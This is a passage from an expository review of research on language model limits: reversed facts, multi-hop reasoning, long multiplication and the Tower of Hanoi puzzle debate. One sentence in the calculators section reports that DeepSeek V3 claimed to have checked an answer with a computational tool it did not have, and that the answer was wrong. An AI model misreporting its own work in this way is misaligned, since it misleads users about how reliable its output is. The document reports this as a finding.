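So a model stores a fact if it passes either storage task, and knows it only if it passes all four questions. Calderon and colleagues ran the questions both with and without "thinking", by which they mean any intermediate text that a model produces before its answer. They always tested storage without it, because a model that thinks might work out a fact it hadn't stored. Some of the results were:

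| Model | Stored | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |

The best models had stored almost everything in the test but often failed to produce it. Part of the difference between the first two columns comes from the definitions, since passing one task out of two is easier than passing four questions out of four. The comparison between directions doesn't have this problem, because it uses two questions in each direction.

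Without thinking, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of the direct questions and 74% of the reverse questions about facts it had stored. All of the 13 models except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on the reverse questions. Including only stored facts favors the direct questions, because the tasks that test storage ask for the same answers. But the pattern remained when the researchers included all the facts, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places.

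Judging by its scores, GPT-5 could also recall some facts only in reverse. Of the facts it had stored, it could recall about 65% in both directions, roughly 18% only in the direct order and 9% only in reverse. If Wikipedia's word order alone determined what a model can recall, there should be almost no facts that it can recall only in reverse. Most of these facts presumably appear in other texts too, some of which give the items in the opposite order. GPT-5 may therefore have read many of the facts in both orders and never had to reverse them, which makes the 74% it could recall in reverse hard to interpret.

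### Choosing an answer and thinking first

When the models had four options to choose from, they no longer did worse on reverse questions. Nine models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models hold the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it.

However, as in Lin and colleagues' multiple-choice test on invented people, a model can succeed by checking each option in the direction it learned the fact. For example, one question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and the options are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. Wikipedia states this fact starting from the band.

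Thinking nearly closed the gap between direct and reverse questions for GPT-5. It raised the score on direct questions by 12 percentage points, to about 95%, and on reverse questions by 19 points, to about 93%. The gap narrowed in nine of the 13 models, but not in Gemini 2.5 Flash or the Gemma 3 models.

It isn't obvious why thinking should help with a question that needs only one fact. Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations:

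- Thinking makes the answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right.
- It lets the model infer the answer from other facts.
- It helps the model find the answer it has stored.

The models trained to think became more consistently correct, whereas more varied answers would have made them less consistent. The Gemma 3 models, which were only prompted to reason, did become less consistent. In the models trained to think, thinking also recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and less than 20% of those they hadn't stored. The researchers therefore favor the third explanation, though they acknowledge that the second would predict some of this difference.

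Writing before answering could help a model with reverse questions by turning each one into several direct ones. The model can list a few bands that might fit and check what it remembers about each. Calderon and colleagues didn't test this explanation. If it is right, a thinking model can answer reverse questions well even though it still stores each fact in only one direction.

How well known a fact was also mattered. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without thinking, it answered correctly in both directions for 84.6% of the stored facts in the first group but only 63.3% in the second. Some of this difference may come from reversal, as texts are less likely to state an obscure fact both ways round.

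### Why 33% and 74% don't make a trend

It is tempting to put GPT-4's 33% next to GPT-5's 74% and conclude that the reversal curse has mostly gone away. But the two tests differ in almost every respect:

| | Berglund and colleagues | Calderon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Parents of celebrities | Many kinds of fact from Wikipedia |
| Facts included | Those GPT-4 had answered forwards | Those the model could produce from the passage |
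| Reverse question | May have several right answers | Reworded to have only one |
| Success | Right at least once in ten attempts | Right in more than half of the attempts, in two wordings |

The rewording gives the model an extra clue. Several films premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so a question about the festival must also name the director, Paola Cortellesi, for *There's Still Tomorrow* to be the only right answer. The model can then find the film through the director instead of the festival. A question about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son has no such clue.

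Measuring a trend requires asking old and new models the same questions. Calderon and colleagues did that for a few generations, and the newer model wasn't always better. Without thinking, GPT-4.1 got more of the facts right than GPT-5, and GPT-5 got more right than GPT-5.2. Their study shows that models as recent as GPT-5 still had a directional gap, that it was modest for Wikipedia facts, and that thinking removed most of it for GPT-5. Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts, as they note, so the gap may well be larger elsewhere.

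### The compositionality gap

In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues asked GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities, which require chaining two facts. The models consistently failed to combine facts that they could recall one at a time, and the researchers called this the compositionality gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the gap as the proportion of examples in which a model gets each of the two steps right but their combination wrong. It reports that the gap persists in newer models, including some from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families. One of its tasks is to give the birth year of a book's author, and another is to add 100 to a number and double the result.

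A gap of this kind counts only failures. Successes are harder to interpret, because a model can answer a two-hop question correctly without combining any facts. Suppose the question is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intended method is to find her birth year, 1984, and then that year's host, the United States. But a model may give that answer without working out the year, because Johansson is American and it has often seen her name near "United States". It could also pick the United States because it is a common answer to questions about countries.

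Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, checked the questions that Press and colleagues used against a large public body of training text. For 85% of the questions, at least one document contained both the celebrity's name and the answer. The figure was 100% for questions about the capital of a celebrity's country.

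### Removing the shortcuts

Yang and colleagues built a new test to exclude these shortcuts. They began with about 100,000 questions and searched 4.8 billion documents from six public collections. They threw out every question whose starting point and answer appeared in the same document, under any of their names, which left 7,232.

The researchers excluded further questions for each model. To catch lucky guesses, they also asked each question with the starting point removed, for instance by replacing "Scarlett Johansson" with "the person", and excluded the question if the model still answered correctly. They also excluded questions where the model wrote down the middle item before answering, because they wanted to measure latent reasoning. The score is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered correctly, counting only those where it knew both separate facts.

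They tested 41 models. The scores of the two best depended almost entirely on what kind of thing linked the two facts:

| Middle item | Questions in the dataset | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All kinds, including cities and universities | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The overall scores of about 8% therefore mostly reflect questions about years, which make up 96% of the dataset. Well over half of all the questions ask who won a Nobel Prize in the year a certain person was born. Few questions are about countries because people and universities often appear in the same document as facts about their country, and the filter removed those cases. The scores above 80% are based on at most 166 questions, 101 of which ask for the national anthem of the country where a university is located. Neither figure is a good estimate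 of how well the models combine facts in general.

Neither memorization alone nor a general ability to join known facts easily explains both figures. If these models could only repeat combinations they had seen, they should have failed on the anthems too, because the filter had removed every university that shared a document with the answer. The searched documents only approximate the models' real training data, but the scores stayed high when Yang and colleagues extended the check to the whole web with Google Search. If the models had a general ability to join facts they know, they shouldn't have failed on more than nine in ten of the questions about years.

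When GPT-4o wrote out its steps, its overall score rose from 7.6% to 92.8%, and the kind of middle item made much less difference. GPT-4o had the facts but could combine them only when it could write down "1984" before going on to the second fact. Larger models were much better than smaller ones when they wrote out their steps and only slightly better when they didn't.

Yang and colleagues also made a version of the dataset without any filtering against shortcuts. On average, the models scored about three times as high on it. Shortcuts probably account for much of the difference. But the filtering may also have removed the best-known people and places, since they appear in documents with almost everything else, and models may be better at combining facts they have learned very well.

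The scores show that the result of a two-hop test depends on which questions the testers choose. The models are from 2024, so the systems in use in 2026 may fail at different rates.

### Checking against the whole training text

The training data for one model, OLMo 7B, is public, so Yang and colleagues could search it instead of a stand-in to check whether a person and an answer had ever appeared together. Copies of the model from 557 points in its training are also available.

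For 110 questions, OLMo gave both of the separate facts correctly at some point in training, apparently not by chance. It answered 13 of the combined questions correctly at some point, and in 12 of those cases it learned the separate facts before it could combine them. The success rate is low and the model is small, but this is the cleanest evidence from ordinary pretraining that a model can join two facts that never appeared together in its training data, because the researchers didn't have to infer what that data contained.

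The reason countries work so much better than years is less clear. Yang and colleagues speculate that facts about countries appear together, or already combined, more often in pretraining data. They also examined the internal activity of one open model, Mistral 7B, as it processed the questions, and found that the middle item was represented more often when it was a country than when it was a year.

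*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation. It builds on Wang and colleagues' experiment with small transformers, but varies the two facts in a chain separately. The models could eventually handle a first fact they had never used in a chain, but not a second one, because their upper layers had learned only to pass on an answer that was already complete.

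If this account holds for pretrained models, a model needs practice in using a fact as the second step. Ordinary text probably provides plenty of practice in going from a place or a person to a country and then to a fact about that country. It rarely goes from a person to their birth year and then to that year's Nobel Prize. Nobody has tested this account on a model the size of GPT-4o.

### Two facts in the prompt

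Putting the fact in the prompt almost eliminated the reversal failure, but it doesn't always make chained facts easy. Part 4.2 of Allen-Zhu and Li's series *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models trained from scratch. The largest had 8 billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens of text. In the test, the models received three people's birth years and a statement that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three. They then had to give the birth year of someone in the second group.

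Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. The largest transformers were right about 50% of the time, but they lost most of that advantage when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text. The other models didn't reliably beat guessing, and changing the wording made no difference.

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* describes a similar case, in which the prompt gives three chains of fathers and sons and asks for John's grandson. The model gave the three possible grandsons probabilities of 33%, 32% and 31%.

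The models in the birth-year test are much smaller than commercial ones, and they had no training in following instructions or reasoning in writing. Balesni and colleagues' Llama model, which is about the same size as the birth-year models but was trained on far more text, did better than chance when both invented facts were in the prompt. Still, the results suggest that reversing and chaining fail for partly different reasons. A model can read a fact in the prompt in either direction, so reversing it takes little more than copying a name. Joining two facts takes a second lookup that depends on the first, whether the facts are in the prompt or in the weights.

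## Deployed models on long multiplication and puzzles

Testers of arithmetic have an advantage over testers of facts because they can make up a multiplication that almost certainly appears nowhere in a model's training text and still know the right answer. But their results differ enormously, mostly because some testers require the model to answer immediately while others let it write out its work or run code.

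### The zero-error horizon

In January 2026 Ryoma Sato tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 under the strictest of these conditions, telling it to answer with only the integer. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* gives the result as a zero-error horizon, the largest problem size up to which a model answers every instance correctly. If the size of a multiplication is its larger factor, then

$$\text{ZEH}=\max\{\,n : \text{the model is right on } a\times b \text{ for all } a,b\le n\,\}$$

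GPT-5.2's horizon was 126. It correctly computed all 15,876 products of numbers up to 126, but gave 10,314 instead of 10,414 for 127 × 82.

A single mistake determines this measure because it requires every answer up to n to be correct. The horizon would be 126 whether GPT-5.2 missed one or all of the 253 products whose larger factor is 127. If it missed only 127 × 82, its accuracy on products up to 127 × 127 was above 99.99%.

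Accuracy, by contrast, is an average over a range the tester chooses, so it can hide a rare error on an easy problem. For example, the open Qwen2.5 models with 32 and 72 billion weights both get 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99 right, but their horizons are 33 and 42.

However, the horizon is unstable. Sato points out that one unlucky error at size 10 would cut a horizon of 100 to 9. The horizon also depends on how the question is worded. Across five wordings, the 32-billion-parameter model's horizon ranged from 33 to 46, a wider spread than the gap between it and the larger model. The horizon is therefore more useful for warning that errors exist than for ranking models.

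GPT-5.2's horizon was much shorter on some tasks that look easier. When asked whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, it was right on all strings of up to four characters but wrong on 11000. A table with 62 entries would cover every string of up to five characters, so GPT-5.2 had failed to memorize the answers as well as to count the 1s.

### Seven sizes of one model

Outsiders can't see how GPT-5.2's multiplication developed, but they can compare the seven sizes of Qwen2.5 models. Sato tested each model on all 9,801 products of numbers from 1 to 99. He counted how often each product appears in C4, a public collection of web text, and calculated the rank correlation between that count and whether the model answered correctly.

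| Weights | Accuracy | Zero-error horizon | Correlation with web frequency | Errors that are a multiple of 10, up to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 55.0% | 0 | 0.27 | 58% |
| 1.5 billion | 75.9% | 20 | 0.20 | 78% |
| 3 billion | 79.3% | 15 | 0.19 | 76% |
| 7 billion | 93.2% | 22 | 0.11 | 84% |
| 14 billion | 97.1% | 26 | 0.07 | 87% |
| 32 billion | 98.6% | 33 | 0.04 | 86% |
| 72 billion | 98.6% | 42 | 0.04 | 90% |

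The small models do seem to memorize. The smallest answers 1 × 1 with 2. The next smallest gets every product up to 20 × 20 right but answers 1 × 21 with 42. Nobody who understood multiplying by 1 would make that mistake, but an unreliable table of memorized products could easily contain it.

Sato interprets the falling correlation as a shift from memorization to algorithms. The fall is real but smaller than it looks, because a model that is almost always right leaves very little for web frequency to explain. If p is the share of wrong answers and no two products are equally common on the web, the correlation can't exceed

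$$\rho_{\max}=\sqrt{3\,p\,(1-p)}$$

The highest possible correlation is 0.86 for the smallest model and 0.21 for the largest. The actual correlation falls from 0.27 to 0.04, but as a share of the possible maximum it falls much less steeply, from about 31% to about 18%. The largest model may still depend somewhat on how common a product is.

Carries provide separate evidence. Sato fitted a regression to the answers of all seven models and found that problems with a digit product of 10 or more, which require a carry, reduced accuracy more in the larger models, relative to their overall accuracy. This fits his interpretation, since a model's accuracy should depend more on how hard a problem is, and less on how common it is, if the model calculates products instead of looking them up. But it doesn't show that the larger models use the school method, because the small rules that Nikankin and colleagues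 found inside other open models would also work on rare products and might also fail more often on hard ones.

### Slipped carries

The 32-billion-parameter model answered 34 × 29 with 1,006 instead of 986, which is off by 20 but has the correct last digit. Sato sees this as the kind of mistake people make when they carry incorrectly, and so as a sign that the model understands the rules.

The details don't quite fit, because the school method carries 3 into the tens place of 34 × 29, and the model would have to carry 5 to get 1,006. GPT-5.2's mistake is a much better example. 127 × 82 is the sum of 254 and 10,160. The tens column is 5 + 6 = 11, and anyone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 10,314.

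The last column of the table counts errors like these two, which differ from the right answer by a multiple of 10, up to 100. To produce such an answer, a model needs only the correct last digit and a rough estimate of the size. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining just these two. An estimate near 1,000 and a final 6 would give 1,006 without any carrying.

*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) examined such errors more closely by giving five small open models 16,991 multiplications of up to 3 × 4 digits and requiring immediate answers. If the models mostly got carries wrong by 1, a wrong digit would usually be one too high or too low, so an even digit would become odd.

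In the tens column, by contrast, Qwen3.5-2B usually got the parity (odd or even) right even when it got the digit wrong. Of its 3,542 wrong tens digits, 92.7% had the same parity as the correct digit. Random errors would match 44.4% of the time, because only four of the nine possible wrong digits have the correct parity. The model evidently computed parity much more reliably than the digit itself. That would make sense if it represents numbers with several periodic features, as Kantamneni and Tegmark found for addition in other models, and the feature with period 2 is the most accurate.

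Of the errors in the ten-thousands column, 64% were off by one, as were 85% of those in the hundred-thousands column. A carrying mistake is a plausible explanation for these, though a slightly wrong estimate of the product's size would produce the same errors.

The odd-even pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models, at 68–70%, and absent in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B, although Bolton and colleagues think those two may have been too inaccurate to show it. They also haven't examined the models' internals yet. Still, the result is a good reason not to infer that a model used the school method just because its answer looks like a human slip.

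### Multiplying in writing

Models can do much longer multiplications when they can write out their work. *LLM Mental Math* (2025) is an informal test of seven products, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In May 2025, several of OpenAI's reasoning models, including o1-mini and o3-mini on its high setting, missed only the last. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 answered all seven correctly in each of five attempts, scoring 35 out of 35, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored only 10.

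These perfect scores are weak evidence. Five attempts at the same product test less than five different products would, and even 35 successes on different problems would be compatible with an error rate of 8%. The digits also follow simple patterns, so a product like 987,654,321 × 123,456,789 may well appear in training text, unlike the product of two random nine-digit numbers. *LLM Mental Math* doesn't state whether the models reasoned in writing or used tools.

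The comparison with 2025 is also uncertain because the earlier version calculated the expected answer to the last product in JavaScript, which rounds whole numbers of that length. That version may therefore have marked a correct answer as wrong, and the older models weren't rerun for the update.

In a larger study, *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) gave eight leading models calculations on numbers with up to 15 significant digits and told them not to use calculators. On multiplication, models that reasoned little or not at all did very poorly, and scores improved only when a model could write many reasoning tokens. The numbers varied in length, so some problems were much easier than a 15 × 15-digit product. But there are far too many pairs of long numbers for anyone to have written down their products, so a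 model that does well must calculate most of its answers, either in its written reasoning or with a hidden tool. Kreitner and colleagues can't rule out a hidden tool in commercial models and treat the scores as upper bounds. They note, however, that the models' written reasoning looked like work without a calculator, and that the models often got the answer wrong.

On the harder kinds of calculation, models used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single answer. Multiplying two 15-digit numbers by the school method takes 225 single-digit products plus the additions, which could be written out concisely in far fewer tokens.

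Models did very well on addition with little or no reasoning. If they represent numbers as dials, there is a mathematical reason why multiplication is harder. Each dial for a sum depends only on the same dial for the two numbers being added, but products have no such rule in general. Kreitner and colleagues argue that to multiply, a network would have to combine many dials at once, in a computation equivalent to multiplying two polynomials and then carrying. They don't claim that commercial models use exactly these dials. But small models that they trained with a different encoding, in which each number is one token made of its binary digits, learned the basic operations almost perfectly.

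The number of digits models can handle varies a good deal between tests. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that leading models stay above 50% accuracy up to eight-digit multiplication, that smaller models collapse at four digits, and that all of them fail at 15. In Kreitner and colleagues' tests, success depended heavily on how much a model wrote, so a claim like "models can multiply eight-digit numbers" means little unless it specifies the model and how much it could write.

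These results are consistent with Sato's. GPT-5.2 missed 127 × 82 when it had to answer at once, and its horizon depends on thousands of products rather than seven. A model that gets one product in 16,000 wrong would almost always pass a seven-product test. The newer models in *LLM Mental Math* might have longer horizons than GPT-5.2, but seven correct products are too few to show this.

Written steps don't remove every error either. On one of the seven products, 1,234,567 × 8,901,234, o3-mini sensibly rewrote the second factor as 9,000,000 − 98,766. It then dropped a digit, rewriting 98,766 as 100,000 − 234 instead of 100,000 − 1,234. Every later step was correct, but the answer was wrong by 1,234,567,000.

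Sato also found that, as of 22 January 2026, GPT-5.2's reasoning version often labeled an 11-character string of parentheses as balanced, though a balanced string must have an even number of characters.

### Calculators and code

A model with a calculator does not have to do the arithmetic itself, and Sato notes that its zero-error horizon may be infinite. But the model still has to decide to use the calculator, give it the right calculation and use the result sensibly.

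The first step can fail because a problem looks easy. A model that would run code for two 15-digit numbers may answer 127 × 82 directly. Sato adds that it may skip a call to save space in its context. Bie and colleagues saw such failures when they let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code in tests of addition up to 100 digits. It usually wrote a short Python program and was far more accurate than the models without tools. Its remaining errors came from not running a program or from copying the program's answer incorrectly.

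Some models write that they used a tool they don't have. In *LLM Mental Math*, DeepSeek V3 wrote that it had checked a product with a "reliable computational tool", but it had no such tool and the product was wrong.

In a word problem, unlike a one-line multiplication, the model must first work out which numbers to combine. Zhao and colleagues found that models given longer word problems often left out a number or counted one twice. A calculator would not fix these errors, because it would be given the wrong numbers to add. Kreitner and colleagues raise a different concern, that a model can't use the intermediate numbers in its own internal processing if it hands every calculation to a calculator.

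### The Tower of Hanoi and other puzzles

Code was also central to a dispute about puzzles. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapses on puzzles beyond a certain size. Its best-known example was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

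The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. Reasoning models solved larger puzzles than models that answered without thinking, but they began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy then dropped to almost zero. Near that point they also wrote less, although they had plenty of token budget left.

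Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. This made almost no difference. Because the models may already have known this famous method, the researchers repeated the test with a less familiar puzzle about swapping rows of checkers. Providing the method didn't help there either.

That result weakens the case that memorization explains the collapse. A model that has only memorized solutions to small puzzles should do better when given the general method. These models were given it and still made illegal moves, as one would expect if the difficulty lies in carrying out a long procedure. Sinha and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they gave models the plan for a long addition.

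The compounding formula doesn't fully explain the collapse. With eight disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first wrong move around move 40. At a constant error rate of one in 40, it would finish the 31-move, five-disk puzzle less than half the time, but it solved that puzzle almost every time. It also made its first mistake earlier with twelve disks than with ten, so the length of the whole puzzle affected its early moves.

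River Crossing is the best evidence that familiarity matters, though it isn't conclusive. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Claude failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that such puzzles are rarer on the web than the Tower of Hanoi. But River Crossing also requires trying out possibilities, while the Tower of Hanoi can be solved by following a mechanical rule, so the difference in performance needn't come from the training data.

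### Replies to the Apple paper

Lawsen, who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that most of the failures came from the design of the tests. He was clearly right that the original test marked models wrong for not solving River Crossing with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, which is impossible. Shojaee and colleagues have since restricted their analysis to smaller cases, and point out that the models had already failed on those.

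Lawsen also blames limits on output length. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit fits the 4,095 moves of a twelve-disk puzzle but not the 8,191 moves of a thirteen-disk one. He acknowledges that the models failed on puzzles well below that size. He suggests that they stopped deliberately, and cites a transcript in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

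This may explain some short answers, but a model that stops early should leave a correct but incomplete list, so it doesn't explain the illegal moves at around move 40. Random choice between likely tokens doesn't explain them either, because DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when the researchers turned that randomness off.

Finally, Lawsen changed the question and asked models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for firm conclusions. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs probably appear in the training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning.

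Both points may be true. The program is short and famous, and the models may well have recalled it. But it solves the puzzle for any number of disks, so a model that has memorized it has memorized an algorithm, and the usual contrast between memorizing and learning a rule doesn't apply. The models could state a general procedure but couldn't reliably carry it out step by step.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether output limits explained the failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each new request from the position it had reached. Each answer was short, but the model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often making legal moves back and forth without making progress. The study ran only ten trials for each number of disks.

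The River Crossing tests in the same study used only solvable puzzles. Gemini reliably moved 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which takes almost 200 crossings. With four seats, two pairs can repeatedly cross and one pair can bring the boat back without separating an actor from their agent. The hardest cases were four and five pairs in a boat for three, where no such routine works.

All the models in this dispute date from 2025, so the problem sizes at which they failed are a poor guide to what models of late 2026 can solve.

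## Whether the failures show memorization, and what they imply for AI risk

An illegal move in the Tower of Hanoi doesn't reveal its cause, and neither does a wrong product or a missing name. Memorization would explain all three, but so would other causes. A failure is evidence for memorization only to the extent that it is likelier under memorization than under the rival explanations. If M is memorization, R a rival explanation and F the failure, Bayes' theorem gives

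$$\frac{P(M\mid F)}{P(R\mid F)}=\frac{P(F\mid M)}{P(F\mid R)}\times\frac{P(M)}{P(R)}$$

How strongly a failure supports M over R depends much more on how probable it is under each hypothesis than on how shocking it looks. Suppose M and R are the only candidates and look equally likely before the test. If the failure has a probability of 95% under M and 90% under R, observing it raises the probability of M from 50% to about 51%. If its probability under R is instead 10%, the same observation raises the probability of M to about 90%.

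The experiments suggest five rivals. For each, there is a test on which it and memorization predict different results:

| Rival explanation | Test | If the model memorizes | If the rival is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training rewards only one direction | Ask reworded questions in the trained direction | It fails these too | It fails only in reverse |
| Training gets stuck in a poor solution | Compare training problems with new ones | Right on the training problems, wrong on the new ones | Wrong on many of both |
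| The network has too little depth | Let the model write out its steps | It still fails on new problems | It can solve new problems |
| The model makes random slips | Compare common and rare problems with equally many steps | More errors on the rare ones | About as many on both |
| The model recalls poorly | Give it a hint or time to think | Little improvement | Large improvement |

More than one explanation can be true of the same model. For example, a network may have memorized the times table and still make random errors when it carries.

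### Reversed facts

Random errors can't explain the reversal curse, because a model that only made random errors would often be right, and GPT-3 scored zero on reversed questions. Limited depth can't explain it either, since finding a name from a description takes no more steps than finding a description from a name.

The one-way training signal explains the reversal curse well. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on one wording of each biography, the models mostly failed on forward questions too, as we would expect if they had memorized the text. Models trained on varied wordings failed only on reverse questions. Berglund and colleagues call the training update "myopic" because, when a model learns to predict B from A, the update doesn't account for having to predict A from B later.

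Neel Nanda, who studies the internals of language models, replied in 2023 that he found the result unsurprising. In his sketch of how a transformer might store the name of Tom Cruise's mother, an attention head brings "Tom" to the position of "Cruise". A unit that responds to the two together then makes "Mary" more likely as the next word and prepares "Lee" and "Pfeiffer" to follow. Recognizing "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and producing "Tom Cruise" would need a different unit, and Nanda could not see a reasonable way for a network to make the lookup symmetric. He expected training on reversed text to work but thought it would sidestep the interesting question of why training in one direction doesn't carry over to the other.

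The evidence also counts against the suggestion that the models had inferred a convention of putting the name first. If every document about Daphne Barrington starts with her name, a model that imitates people might avoid starting with her description. But a model that had linked the description to her name and suppressed the link should make her name clearly less probable than other names, and Berglund and colleagues found no significant difference.

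"Memorize" is an odd criticism for single facts, because nobody can work out the name of Tom Cruise's mother from a rule. The models failed to learn the general rule that such facts can be reversed, and results conflict on whether models can learn it. When Coda-Forno and colleagues trained models on thousands of facts in both directions, the models still didn't reverse the remaining ones. Wang and Sun's models did, as long as each person was represented by a single vector. If the failure came from a general tendency to memorize, we wouldn't expect the result to depend on how the model represents names.

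Poor recall seems to explain part of the failure in deployed models. GPT-5 recovered most of the reversals it had missed when it could think before answering, though it may have done so by checking candidate answers in the direction it had learned.

### Long multiplication

The small network that Bai and colleagues trained only on answers does not seem to have memorized even its training problems. They report that its training error stopped falling while it was still getting the middle digits wrong. They could also rule out limited depth as the cause of the failure, because a network of the same size learned the task with different training. The early stage of Wang and colleagues' two-hop experiment looks more like memorization, because the model correctly answered over 99% of the training questions but fewer than 10% of the new ones.

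Dziri and colleagues suggested both that GPT-3 matches familiar patterns and that its errors compound. Its abrupt failure on problem sizes it wasn't trained on is better evidence for pattern matching than the decline in its accuracy.

Their explanation of why scratchpads didn't help has held up less well. They attributed the failure to transformers producing one token after another, and argued that step-by-step instruction could not fix this. GPT-2 Small also produces one token after another, but it later multiplied nine-digit numbers perfectly after training on written steps for numbers of that size.

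For newer models, random slips look like a stronger rival to memorization as an explanation of the failures. In Sato's tests, only the smaller Qwen models had accuracy that clearly depended on how common a product was on the web. But GPT-5.2 misjudged the same string of parentheses through two different interfaces, which Sato takes as a sign of a fundamental weakness in that area. The repeated error is evidence against pure chance, but it doesn't show that the weakness is a gap in a memorized table.

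### Combining steps

Writing out the steps raised GPT-4o's score on Yang and colleagues' two-hop questions to over 90%, so most of its earlier failures came from having to join the facts internally. The model may have too few layers to look up one fact after another, or training may have stored the facts in a way that makes them hard to join. Balesni and colleagues' results favor the second explanation, because Llama could join an invented fact to a real one but failed to join two invented ones, though both tasks take two lookups.

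In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati (2024) gives the most developed case for memory as the general explanation. He argues that language models do "approximate retrieval", meaning they reconstruct a likely continuation word by word instead of fetching a stored text. This is looser than memorization in the ordinary sense. He says these models are almost as bad as people at memorizing anything exactly, and that this is why they can produce new text at all.

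His group tested the idea on planning problems such as Blocks World, a classic task in which blocks must be restacked. GPT-4 solved about 30% of these problems. When the researchers renamed the objects and actions, which leaves the logical problem the same, GPT-4's accuracy fell sharply. Ordinary planning software could still solve the renamed problems.

Renaming is a good test because it doesn't change the number of steps. If a model's errors come from random slips or limited depth, its score should stay about the same, but if the model relies on retrieval, its score should drop. A drop is not quite conclusive, since familiar words also carry useful meaning. For example, anyone who has handled blocks knows that you can't easily pull one out from under another, and using that knowledge is different from retrieving a finished plan.

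Kambhampati's claim about fine-tuning is harder to test. He holds that if fine-tuning made a model better at planning, it would only have turned planning into retrieval. But if failure and success after training both count as signs of retrieval, neither result can be evidence for it. He acknowledges that reasoning is hard to distinguish from retrieval, and compares the problem to job interviews. An interviewer who asked why manhole covers are round may once have learned how a candidate thinks, but now mostly learns who has studied lists of interview questions.

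### Whether people fail in the same way

People find it hard to say the alphabet backwards, but lists are a special case. This weakens a common defense of the models, that people also struggle to recall things in reverse. Kahana's *Associative symmetry and memory theory* (2002) reviewed experiments in which people studied random pairs of words and then had to recall one word of a pair from the other. In most of them, people did about equally well in both directions, in some cases after seeing each pair only once. Order matters much more when people recall a whole list. After recalling one word, they are about twice as likely to continue with the word that followed it as with the one before.

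Psychologists have proposed two explanations for how people store a pair. One is that they form a separate link in each direction, and the other is that they form a single association that works both ways. Kahana compares these ideas using mathematical models of memory, the simplest of which has its own reversal curse. Let each word be a vector, and store the pairs (a₁, b₁), (a₂, b₂) and so on in a matrix:

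$$W=\sum_j b_j a_j^{\top}$$

If the vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, then

$$W a_k=b_k\qquad\text{and}\qquad W b_k=0$$

The first word retrieves the second perfectly, but the second retrieves nothing. To recall in both directions, the matrix must also store the reverse of each pair, possibly with a different strength:

$$W=\sum_j\left(\gamma_f\, b_j a_j^{\top}+\gamma_b\, a_j b_j^{\top}\right)$$

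People behave as if the forward strength γ_f and the backward strength γ_b were about equal. When Kahana tested the same pairs twice, success in one direction predicted success in the other almost perfectly, which he took as evidence for a single association. Aenugu and Huber warn that differences between people and between word pairs can make memory look more symmetric than it is. Someone with a good memory tends to do well on both tests, however they store the pairs.

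Facts are also more like meaningful pairs than random ones, and people may store the two kinds differently. In *Semantic knowledge influences whether novel episodic associations are represented symmetrically or asymmetrically*, Popov, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had people study unrelated pairs, such as "baker" and "mountain", and related ones, such as "hunter" and "forest". They then tested each pair repeatedly in alternating directions. Performance on the unrelated pairs improved with every test. Performance on the related pairs improved only between tests in the same direction, as if each direction had its own link that practice strengthened separately. People may therefore resemble the repaired models that seem to store each direction separately, although people learned to recall the pairs in both directions from the same study material, without any repair.

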